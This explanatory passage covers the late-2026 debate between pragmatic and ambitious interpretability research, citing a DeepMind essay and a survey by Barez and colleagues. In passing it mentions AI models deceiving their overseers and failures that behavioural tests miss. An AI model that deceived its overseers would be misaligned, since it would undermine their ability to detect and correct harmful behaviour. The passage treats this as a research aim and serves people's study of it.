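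When the goal is scientific understanding, an explanation's generality matters most, and its practical benefits may be impossible to predict. A reader of Google DeepMind's essay doubted that Newton or Darwin could have said in advance how their theories would change the world. The DeepMind team agrees that some researchers should follow their curiosity, but recommends checking after about two weeks whether the work has led to a testable prediction.

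### The debate in late 2026

The two sides don't seem to have moved much, since Barez and colleagues still use the 2025 essays to represent them in their November 2026 survey. They recommend pragmatic work to people who need safety measures soon, and ambitious work to those whose main goal is to guarantee that a model will not behave harmfully. They rate the ambitious approach higher for resisting deception, but they seem to be rating what it would offer if it succeeded, because they also warn that even its most careful findings can be consistent with several explanations.

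The survey treats the approaches as compatible and suggests that models designed to be readable may combine them. It says developers should generally be allowed to release models they do not fully understand, except in special cases such as high-stakes uses. According to the survey, mechanistic analysis is likely to remain indispensable in the near term for diagnosing failures that behavioural tests miss, but there is no agreement on whether better training will eventually make such analysis unnecessary.
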